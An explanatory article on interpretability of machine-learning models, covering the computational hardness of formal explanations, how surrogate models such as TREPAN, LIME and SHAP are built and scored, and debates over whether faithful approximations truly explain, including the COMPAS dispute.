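Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore studied a looser requirement, that the chosen features preserve the output with at least a certain probability. For a single decision, knowing more features can lower this probability. Suppose a bank refuses only people who have missed a payment and have no savings, and all four combinations are equally common. For an applicant who has missed a payment but has savings, the chance of approval is 75% when neither feature is known, 50% when only the missed payment is known, and 100% when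 both are known. Averaged over all four kinds of applicant, the chance of matching the bank's decision rises at each step, from 62.5% to 75% to 100%.

The average never falls when a feature is added, so an algorithm can start with all the features and remove them one by one until no more can be removed. When the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. No feature can be removed from the resulting set, though a smaller set may exist. For single decisions, finding such a set remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

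### Ensembles and sets of rules

Combining even a few simple models can make explanations hard to compute. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that two linear classifiers are enough to make finding the minimum change NP-complete and checking a sufficient reason coNP-complete. With five, finding the minimum sufficient reason is as hard as it is for a neural network.

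The subset-sum problem shows why two classifiers are enough. Suppose one outputs "yes" if a total is at least 100, the other outputs "yes" if the same total is at most 100, and the ensemble outputs "yes" only if both do. Getting a "yes" then requires finding coefficients that add up to exactly 100. As with counting, this is hard only if the coefficients have many digits. With small whole numbers, a table of possible totals gives the answer quickly.

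If an ensemble has a fixed number of decision trees, a computer can find the minimum change, check a sufficient reason and count completions in polynomial time by going through every combination of one ending from each tree. Three trees with 1,000 endings each have a billion combinations, which is manageable. A hundred trees with four endings each have about 10<sup>60</sup> combinations, despite having far fewer endings in total. Bassan and colleagues show that the problems remain hard even when the size of the individual models is limited, and they advise people who want computable explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. Those deep trees may still be too large for anyone to read.

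Explanations can be harder to compute for sets of if-then rules than for decision trees. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, analysed trees, rule sets, rule lists and ensembles of each. For a single tree, a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed. For a single rule set, this is coNP-hard, even when every rule is short. Unlike the branches of a tree, rules can overlap in complicated ways, so even checking whether there could be an applicant to whom no rule applies can be a hard logic problem. The problems become manageable if both the number of rules in each set and the number of sets are small.

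### Restricting the questions to realistic inputs

A minimum change may be useless if it describes an applicant who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years at the same employer. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies what happens when a second model, called a detector, rules out unrealistic inputs.

If the detector is a neural network, all three main questions become as hard for decision diagrams and linear classifiers as for networks. A bank that replaces its network with a short tree, but uses a network to decide which applicants are realistic, therefore loses the tree's computational advantage in the worst case. Finding the minimum change for a linear classifier is NP-complete even if the detector is also a linear classifier, because the pair can again require a total to be exactly 100. Trees with tree detectors avoid this problem because a computer can efficiently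 merge the two into a single tree.

These results apply to any detector of the given type, including one that identifies realistic inputs only approximately.

### Size and nonlinearity as causes

Models of the same size can differ greatly in how hard their explanations are to compute, even though complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with size. The linear network with 3,001,000 weights reduces to 1,000 coefficients, and sorting those is enough to find a minimum change for any threshold on its output. No comparable method is known for ReLU networks with as many weights. Explanations are also harder to compute for the hundred small trees than for the three large ones.

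Additive models give a clearer test of whether nonlinearity makes explanations hard to compute. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) considers models that add up one curve per feature and compare the total with a threshold. If each feature takes only a few possible values, finding the minimum change and finding the minimum sufficient reason are both in P, however curved the model is. A computer finds the highest and lowest value of each curve and then ranks the features, much as it does for a linear classifier. For networks that mix their features, the same problems are NP-complete and Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete, respectively. This agrees with the comparison of the additive and mixed networks, where the difficulty came from interactions between features.

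The advantage shrinks when features can take a very large or continuous range of values. If each curve is itself a neural network, finding the minimum change becomes NP-complete, because a deep network can divide the range of even a single input into exponentially many pieces, which can make the lowest point of its curve hard to find. The problem remains easy for smooth curves made of simple polynomials. Nonlinearity can therefore make explanations hard to compute even when features don't interact, but only if the individual curves are complicated enough.

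Interactions do not always make an explanation hard to compute. A decision tree can contain many of them, yet the smallest input change that alters its prediction is easy to find because the tree lists every case separately. The list may be enormous, though, as it is for 20-bit parity.

### Computing time and human understanding

None of these results measures what a person understands. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a test of whether a formal definition of interpretability agrees with common beliefs about which models are interpretable. They do not claim to have found the right definition, and they list their focus on the worst case as a limitation.

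This definition does not always match human understanding. An algorithm can quickly find the smallest input change that flips the output of a linear classifier with a million features, but nobody could read that classifier. The 441-parameter network for 20-bit parity belongs to a class for which the three questions are hard to answer, but anyone who knows the parity rule can answer them immediately for this network. Changing any one input flips the output, a sufficient reason needs all 20 inputs, and half of the completions give a "yes" whenever at least one input is open. The complexity results compare classes of models, so they do not show that any particular network is hard to explain.

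Small cases of hard problems can also be easy. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can run the model on all 1,048,576 combinations. With 100 inputs, the search can be limited to small changes, since an applicant would have little use for a list of 40. There are about 79 million ways to change up to five of the 100 inputs, and a computer that runs the model a million times a second would try them all in 80 seconds. Trying all changes to up to ten inputs would take more than seven months. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that this kind of search works for any model that runs in polynomial time, as long as the minimum change is small.

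Sufficient reasons, by contrast, can be very hard to verify even when they are short. Confirming that five of the 100 inputs guarantee the output means showing that none of the 2<sup>95</sup> ways of filling in the others changes it.

The hardness proofs rely on models built to encode difficult puzzles, and trained models may be easier to explain. For instance, trained networks had far fewer linear regions than the theoretical maximum, which is a reason for caution about worst-case results. Artelt and colleagues note that approximate search methods often find useful explanations, and they call for more research on average cases. Most of the results they survey assume that features take discrete values, and much less is known about continuous features.

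The worst-case results matter most to someone who needs a guarantee. A bank can run the network once to confirm that a proposed change to the input flips its decision, but the bank may be unable to show that no smaller change would. Artelt and colleagues conclude that some types of model may be unsuitable for applications that require exact answers. The bank could quickly find the smallest change that flips a surrogate tree's output, but that change might not flip the network's.

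## How surrogate models are built and scored

Findings from a surrogate apply to the network only if the two models behave alike. Whether they do depends on how the surrogate is built, and a poor scoring method can miss differences between them.

### Imitating a whole model

A global surrogate imitates a model across all its inputs. The bank could build one for its network in four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as 10,000 past applications.
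2. Run the network on each input and record the outputs.
3. Fit a readable model, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules or a linear model, to the recorded outputs.
4. Run both models on inputs that played no part in step 3, and measure how closely they agree.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to look inside the network. In step 3, the tree learns from the network's outputs rather than from whether borrowers repaid, so if the network wrongly refuses self-employed people, a good surrogate will too. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes much the same procedure for car insurance prices.

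*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced an algorithm of this kind called TREPAN. Ordinary tree algorithms run short of data as the tree grows. One of the paper's datasets had 303 heart patients, and four even splits would leave only about 19 on each branch. TREPAN avoids this problem by generating as many further cases as it needs and using the network to classify them. To choose a test for a branch, it generates cases that would reach that branch, drawing each feature's value at random from the range seen in the training data. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test.

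A test in TREPAN can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of a missed payment, no savings and no steady job". The algorithm first extends the branch where it could most increase the tree's agreement with the network. To estimate this, it multiplies the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 10% of cases and 50% disagreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it before a branch with 40% of cases and 10% disagreement, which scores 0.04. The tree stops growing when every branch almost certainly contains a single class, or when it has 15 tests.

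Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with the networks and with trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data:

| Dataset | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: C4.5 | Accuracy: TREPAN | TREPAN's agreement with the network | Tests: C4.5 | Tests: TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
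| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference for promoters could be due to chance. They also had fewer tests, but a single test could include several conditions. The promoter trees averaged 23.8 conditions, about twice as many as C4.5's, and disagreed with the network on one case in seven.

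### Agreement rates and R²

Fidelity is usually an agreement rate when the models output categories, as in Craven and Shavlik's experiments:

agreement rate = inputs on which both models give the same category / all inputs tested

When the outputs are numbers, a common measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)²

Here f is the complex model, g is the surrogate, m is the average of f's outputs, and the sums run over the inputs tested. An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the model exactly, 0 means it does no better than always giving the model's average output, and a negative value means it does worse.

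A useless surrogate can have a high agreement rate. Suppose the bank's network refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate that always outputs "approve" agrees with it on the other 900, so its fidelity is 90%, but it explains nothing about whom the network refuses. Suppose a short tree refuses 80 of the same 100 applicants, plus 30 that the network approves. It agrees with the network on 950 cases, so its fidelity is 95%, only five points higher, although it reproduces most of the refusals.

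One remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each category, which Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, include in their review of ways to evaluate explanations. The constant surrogate then scores 100% on approvals and 0% on refusals, while the tree scores 97% and 80%. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, instead compares the surrogate's error with that of a simple reference model:

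skill = 1 − surrogate's error / reference model's error

If the reference always outputs "approve", the tree's skill is 1 − 5% / 10% = 0.5 and the constant surrogate's is 0. Burger applies the formula to squared differences between probabilities, and R² is the version that uses the model's average output as the reference. Craven and Shavlik did not report how often a constant answer would have agreed with their networks, so a figure like 85.7% is hard to judge.

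Scores also depend on the inputs in step 4, as the XOR network shows. On the four input pairs made of 0s and 1s, the best linear surrogate always outputs 0.5 and has an R² of 0. A tree that tests whether each input is above 0.5 needs four leaves and matches all four outputs, so its agreement rate is 100% and its R² is 1. But the network also accepts values between 0 and 1, and at (0.4, 0.4) it outputs 0.8 while the tree outputs 0.

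If the test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tree's mean squared error is 1/6. Always predicting the network's average output, 2/3, gives an error of only 1/18, so the tree's R² is 1 − 3 = −2. If outputs of at least 0.5 count as "yes", the tree's agreement rate falls to 75%, the same as for a surrogate that always outputs "yes". The same tree can therefore be a perfect surrogate or a worthless one, depending on which inputs matter to the person using it.

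A surrogate can also score well on new inputs but be too long to read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) used the language model GPT-6 Astra to write surrogates for 32 models that predicted stroke patients' outcomes. In the main test, GPT-6 Astra could run each model on any input but could not inspect its internals. On data from patients who joined the trial later, its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler surrogate designed by an analyst. The analyst's surrogate had 42 terms, while GPT-6 Astra's had a median of 128, about 25 of which multiplied two features. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not understand such a formula at a glance, and they expect a shorter one to be less faithful.

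Both kinds of surrogate were least faithful to the neural networks. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.941 on these networks, but their log odds differed from the networks' by an average of 0.269, enough to turn a 50% risk into a 57% risk. Access to the weights of two of the networks hardly helped, raising the mean R² from 0.947 to 0.951.

### Imitating a model near one input

A local surrogate has an easier task, because it needs to match the model only near the case that someone wants to explain. The widely used method LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, works like this for a text classifier:

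1. Create many altered copies of the text by deleting random words.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present, using only a few words.

The coefficients are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimizes

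L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The loss L measures how badly g imitates the classifier f on the altered copies z of the original x:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The kernel width σ determines how quickly the weight π falls as the distance D grows. With σ = 0.5, a copy at a distance of 0.25 has a weight of 0.78 and a copy at a distance of 1 has a weight of 0.02. The complexity penalty Ω keeps the surrogate short. In the text version, it is 0 for models with up to K words and infinite for longer ones. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K words with lasso regression and then refits their coefficients.

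Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on new examples. For one message, the words with the most influence included "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message's header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation showed that the classifier used words unrelated to either topic, a fault that could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

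"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also describes two limits of the method. Switching patches of an image on and off cannot explain a classifier that labels all sepia photographs "retro". And if a model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear surrogate may be faithful there, although the surrogate's error on the altered copies can reveal this.

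A local linear surrogate for the XOR network is exact as long as the altered inputs stay within one linear region, but it can be far off outside that region. Near (0.3, 0.3), the network's output is x1 + x2, so the surrogate has slopes of +1 and +1. Near (0.9, 0.9), the output is 2 − x1 − x2, so the slopes are −1 and −1. The surrogate fitted near (0.3, 0.3) gives 1.8 at (0.9, 0.9), where the network outputs 0.2. The one fitted near (0.9, 0.9) gives 1.4 at (0.3, 0.3), where the network outputs 0.6.

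If the altered inputs instead cover everything between 0 and 1 evenly, both surrogates become the constant 2/3. Narrowing the neighbourhood does not fix this at the input (0.5, 0.5), which lies on the border between two regions. Raising both inputs from there lowers the output, and so does lowering both. A linear fit to points spread evenly around (0.5, 0.5) still has slopes of 0, which wrongly suggests that neither input matters.

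### SHAP's weighted regression

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced another widely used method, SHAP. One version, Kernel SHAP, also fits a linear model to altered copies in which some features are missing, but it has no complexity penalty and its weights do not measure closeness. With M features, a copy that keeps k of them has the weight

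(M − 1) / (C(M, k) × k × (M − k))

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With ten features, a copy that keeps nine has a weight of 0.1, and so does a copy that keeps only one. A copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME would give the copy with only one feature left a small weight because it is so unlike the original.

The formula divides by zero for the original and for the copy with no features left, so both get infinite weight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the method therefore requires the surrogate to match the model exactly at these two points. LIME does not require this, so its surrogate may be wrong even about the case it is meant to explain.

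Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights produce Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, over every order in which the features could be added. They also proved that no other linear surrogate of this kind satisfies three conditions:

- It matches the model's output for the case.
- Missing features get no credit.
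- A feature's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

They argue that LIME's weights, by contrast, are heuristic. The choice of weights matters in practice because *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the two sets divide the credit for nonlinear effects quite differently.

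The conditions do not settle what "missing" means, because most models need a value for every input. For the XOR network's output at (1, 1), three ways to fill in a missing input give three explanations:

| A missing input becomes | Output with both missing | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 with equal chance, averaging the outputs | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
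| the average input, 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

All three totals equal the network's output. In the first row, each input raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so its credit is 0. The resulting surrogate always outputs 0, which is right at (1, 1) and (0, 0) but wrong by 1 at the other two points.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, prove that SHAP can also credit features that have no effect near the case. Suppose a bank approves employed applicants if they have a high income and self-employed applicants if they have savings, and each of the three features is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", independently of the others. For an employed applicant with a high income and savings, SHAP starts from the average output of 0.5 and credits 0.375 to income, 0.125 to savings and 0 to employment. Savings make no difference to an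 employed applicant, but they receive credit because SHAP also averages over cases in which the applicant's employment is unknown. This is a reasonable way to compare the applicant with the average one, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know whether savings affected their own result. LIME made the same kind of mistake in the paper's experiments.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

Amoukou and Brunel also tested how much LIME's explanations depend on the kernel width. They trained a random forest on a German credit dataset with 1,000 applicants and 20 features, and explained its outputs using two widths. Halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients, so some features that seemed to help an applicant under one width seemed to hurt them under the other, although the forest had not changed.

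A good average score over a neighbourhood can hide large errors near its centre. Burger trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and picked 50 inputs where its output was close to 50%. For each, he fitted a logistic regression to randomly altered versions of the input and tested it on others from the same neighbourhood. The mean squared difference in probability was 0.0536 overall but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the input. Skill relative to a constant prediction fell from 0.74 to 0.26. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they had little effect on the average. At the 50 inputs themselves, the surrogates were off by 19 percentage points on average. These inputs were unusually difficult because they lay on the border between the two groups, but people with borderline cases often have the most interest in an explanation.

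Altered inputs may also be impossible, and how often this happens depends heavily on the data. When Burger added random noise to five features of people in a census dataset, about 73% of the results broke physical limits, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Many people in the data have zero for both, and random noise makes at least one of their zeros negative three times out of four. Keeping the correlations between features did not help. LIME's own procedure produced only 0.2% impossible cases, but on a different set of features that excluded capital gains and losses.

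In another experiment, Burger explained a random forest's outputs for 250 people, each time using the 150 most similar people in the training data as the neighbourhood. Drawing a second sample from the same neighbours changed which feature had the largest coefficient in 8% of cases. Shuffling each feature separately among the neighbours changed it in 20%, yet the surrogates' mean squared error on new people rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066. Two surrogates can therefore have nearly the same fidelity but weight different features most heavily. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used open language models as surrogates for closed ones and similarly found that models with matching predictions did not necessarily rely on the same parts of the input.

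With LIME's own altered inputs, the top feature changed in 90% of cases and the error rose to 0.0172. Burger warns that these inputs differed from the others in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused these results.

### More flexible local surrogates

If a straight line fits badly, one option is to use a surrogate that can bend. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tested a method called HF-LIME, which differs from LIME in two ways. It draws the altered inputs directly from the neighbourhood instead of drawing them widely and reweighting them, and it fits a model made of bent lines and their products. An earlier method, LEMON, uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, so comparing all three separates the two changes. The table shows the root mean squared error (the square root of the mean squared error) on a credit dataset:

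| Model explained | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Neural network | 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| Neural network | 2.9 (LIME's default) | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Random forest | 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.074 |
| Random forest | 2.9 (LIME's default) | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |

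At its default width, LIME's error on the neural network was above 0.5. A surrogate that always gave 0.5 would have done better, because the outputs are probabilities and its error could never exceed 0.5. Most of the improvement on the neural network came from the sampling, while for the random forest the bent surrogate also helped considerably. Across five datasets, HF-LIME's error was on average 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. But LEMON did better on a neural network trained on breast cancer data, with an error of 0.228 at the default width compared with 0.287 for HF-LIME. The test points came from the sampling method that LEMON and HF-LIME use, which may have favoured them over LIME.

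Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, explained a neural network with four hidden layers using a decision tree with gradual tests, in which an input near a cut-off partly follows both branches. They measured both fidelity and stability. To measure stability, they repeated each explanation with new random inputs and calculated how similar the lists of coefficients were. A stability of 1 means that the lists, treated as vectors, always pointed in the same direction.

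| Dataset | R²: linear | R²: ordinary tree | R²: neural tree | Stability: linear | Stability: neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity of the three on seven of the eight datasets, but the linear surrogate scored highest on Ames Housing. GLIME, a linear method that changes only the sampling, scored even higher on that dataset, with an R² of 0.913. A flexible surrogate is therefore not always the best way to improve fidelity.

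It may also be less stable, as the result for handwritten digits shows. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation could increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but that would help only someone who runs the method many times and compares the scores. A stable method can also fit poorly. DLIME, a variant that fits its surrogates to existing training cases instead of random ones, had a perfect stability of 1 on every dataset, but its R² on California Housing was only 0.260.

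## Whether a close approximation is an explanation

Even a surrogate with high and stable fidelity may not explain the model it imitates. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, people should use readable models from the start instead of such explanations.

### Rudin's dilemma

Her argument against surrogates has four steps:

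1. A surrogate either gives the same output as the complex model on every input or differs from it on some.
2. If it always gives the same output, nobody needs the complex model, because the readable one can do its job.
3. If it differs on some inputs, it misrepresents the complex model there.
4. People cannot know for certain whether a particular explanation is one of the wrong ones, so they can trust neither the explanations nor the complex model.

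The second step holds for future decisions. Once someone has reduced the linear network's 3,001,000 weights to 1,000 coefficients, there is no reason to keep the network. But an exact surrogate can still explain decisions that the complex model has already made. If a bank used the network to refuse an applicant last year, the applicant wants an explanation of that network's output, even if the bank now uses a different model.

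The fourth step is weaker. Rudin points out that a surrogate that agrees with the original model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. But the bank can identify these cases by running both models on each applicant, and it can withhold the surrogate's explanation when they disagree. It can run the same check on any change an applicant is considering, such as paying off a debt. The check cannot establish whether the two models reach the same output for the same reasons.

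A bad explanation also does not automatically make the complex model untrustworthy, since people may have other evidence that it works. Grote discusses reliabilism, the view that clinical trials can justify using an opaque medical model, just as they justify using a drug whose mechanism nobody understands. He objects that a model's performance can change from one hospital to the next far more than a drug's does. One model for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade.

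### The same outputs for different reasons

Suppose that in the bank's 1,000 past applications, every renter moved within the last three years and no homeowner did. The network refuses recent movers and doesn't use home ownership. A surrogate that refuses renters makes the same decision as the network on all 1,000 applications, and on any new ones that follow the same pattern. Its fidelity is 100%, but a refused applicant who relied on it would think they had to buy a home, when staying at the same address for three years would be enough.

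The bank can expose the mistake by running both models on an invented applicant who has rented the same flat for ten years. TREPAN and LIME also generate artificial cases, which can break up such correlations but may include impossible people. Outsiders who study a secret model usually have only its past outputs, so they cannot run this test.

Rudin gives the example of models that predict reoffending, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a surrogate could approximate such a model fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest for Black defendants. A judge who took that rule as an explanation of the model would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

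### The dispute over COMPAS

Something like this may have happened with COMPAS, the secret program that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which included a logistic regression that predicted the scores from race, age, criminal history and other features. Race had a large coefficient, and ProPublica concluded that being African-American led to a higher score even after allowing for the other features.

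The regression assumed that age has a linear effect. A small invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a risk score depends only on age, and is 8 at age 20, 3 at age 40 and 2 at age 60. Half of group A is 20 and the other half is 60, while everyone in group B is 40. The following linear model reproduces every score exactly:

score = 9 − 0.15 × age + 2 × (1 for group A, 0 for group B)

The linear model adds two points for belonging to group A, although the real score ignores group membership. The two points make up for the score's curve with age, which a straight line cannot follow. The error would show up only for someone like a 40-year-old in group A, who gets 5 from the linear model instead of 3.

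Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, looked for a curve in the relationship between COMPAS scores and age. According to its documentation, the COMPAS score is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales based on a questionnaire. People with no criminal record before their current arrest should therefore have the lowest scores for their age, and those scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, the lowest score falls by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

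Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve from the COMPAS scores and trained four kinds of model to predict what was left, with and without race as a feature. Including race reduced the error by only about 1.5% to 3%. They hypothesize that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

Their reanalysis gives good reason to reject ProPublica's coefficient as evidence of what COMPAS calculates, but it is weaker evidence that race plays almost no part. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items behind the subscales for work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. COMPAS could also depend on race even if adding race improves accuracy only slightly, because features correlated with race may already supply most of the same information. Both they and ProPublica were fitting approximations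 to a model they could not run. ProPublica also examined whether COMPAS makes different kinds of error for Black and white defendants, which is a separate question about its outputs.

### Models that are false in useful ways

Some philosophers respond to the dilemma by arguing that a model can be wrong in places and still explain. Scientists routinely explain things with idealizations, which are deliberate distortions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the ideal gas law, which treats gas particles as if they never interacted, though they do. At low pressure and high temperature, these interactions make almost no difference to how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and leaving them out helps people see what does make a difference.

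Her contrasting example is the Dutch health institute RIVM's model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption. The gas law also contains falsehoods, but they concern something that hardly matters to its users' question, whereas the nitrogen model's false assumption distorted the answer.

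Defenders of LIME argue that its linear models resemble the gas law, because they leave out features with little influence and draw attention to the important ones. Under the standard Sullivan applies, this defense works only if the linear models distort nothing that affects the output. She concludes from a qualitative analysis that leading feature-importance methods often fail to meet this standard, as do explanations that list minimal changes to the input.

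For the XOR network, the surrogate x1 + x2 is exact when the sum is between 0 and 1 but not for the network as a whole, so a reader who knows that range can rely on it there. The best linear fit to evenly spread inputs is the constant 2/3, which leaves out both inputs even though they are the only things that affect the output.

An idealization is therefore useful only if we know where it is accurate. Physicists can add correction terms to the gas law and watch them become negligible as the pressure falls. People who build surrogates have an advantage, because they can usually run the original model and measure the error directly. But low error on a sample of inputs does not guarantee low error on the rest, and for large networks such a guarantee may be infeasible to compute. The idealization reply also does not justify the surrogate that refuses renters, because that surrogate presents an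 irrelevant feature as the one that matters.

Another reply is that a surrogate is like a summary, which has to leave out detail to be short. Rudin herself suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That describes many of them fairly, and a summary can be useful. But a summary shouldn't add anything that isn't in the original. A short tree that omits a rule affecting five applicants in 1,000 is incomplete, while the tree that refuses renters contains a rule the model doesn't have. The invented rule is the worse fault, yet it doesn't lower the fidelity score at all, while the omission lowers it slightly.

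A summary can also be too short to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one highlighting the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute". The maps look nearly identical, but someone who saw only the husky map might think it explained why the network recognized a dog.

### Close to the network, far from the data

A surrogate can also follow a complex model closely yet lose the accuracy that justified using that model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate matched those outputs with an R² of 0.92. Measured against the real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67.

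The surrogate was unlikely to beat the ordinary linear model, because linear regression finds the best linear fit to its training data. It turned out to be less accurate than the linear model. A bank that had chosen a network over a linear model for its accuracy could find that its surrogate reproduces most of the network's behavior without keeping much of its advantage in accuracy.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network and a surrogate on California house prices from only the middle 80% of areas by income, then tested them on richer and poorer areas as well. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors against the real prices.

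| Areas tested | Surrogate's R² against the network | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Poorest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate was equally faithful to the network in the middle and richest areas, but it predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle areas and more accurately in the richest ones. Its fidelity therefore gave no indication that the network had become unreliable.

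These results show that a surrogate's fidelity to a network is not evidence about the world, which supports Räz's distinction between understanding a model and using it to understand something else. They do not show that the surrogates misdescribed the networks, because a perfect surrogate of an inaccurate network would be inaccurate too.

### What feature credits can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on SHAP and any other method that meets two conditions. First, the credits for all features must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some reference group. Second, if the model has no interactions between features, each feature's credit must depend only on that feature's own curve. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to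 the case, also meets both conditions.

SHAP can give a feature the same credit in two models that respond to it in opposite ways. Suppose income is the only feature, incomes are spread evenly between 20 and 60 thousand, and an applicant earns 40 thousand. Each extra thousand adds one point to the score in model A and subtracts one in model B. Each model gives this applicant exactly its average score, so SHAP gives income a credit of 0 in both.

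Now suppose both models also subtract 20 points from the score of everyone who earns more than 50 thousand. A quarter of people do, so the average score falls by 5, and SHAP gives income a credit of +5 in both models. A small raise would still help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The credit changed because of how the models score people with much higher incomes.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two ways a model could behave near a case, some pair of models behaves in those two ways and receives the same credit. This holds if the type of model is flexible enough, as moderately large ReLU networks are, and if the reference group includes people outside the range of interest. If someone uses the credit to guess whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, their worst-case success rate on models where the output rises and their worst-case success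 rate on models where it falls add up to at most 100%, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

People do draw such conclusions from credits. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

A worst-case theorem might not matter for networks trained on real data, so the methods were also tested on such networks. The experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. The task was to infer, from the credit a method gave a feature, whether raising or lowering that feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, LIME and methods based on the model's slope at the case being explained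 sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

Their alternative is to choose a precise question and run the model enough times to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changing ten features by up to 5% ever moves the output by more than 1%. The check never raises a false alarm and detects more than 90% of real effects, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. But if a loan applicant wants to know what a raise of two thousand would do, one extra run is enough, and no surrogate is needed.

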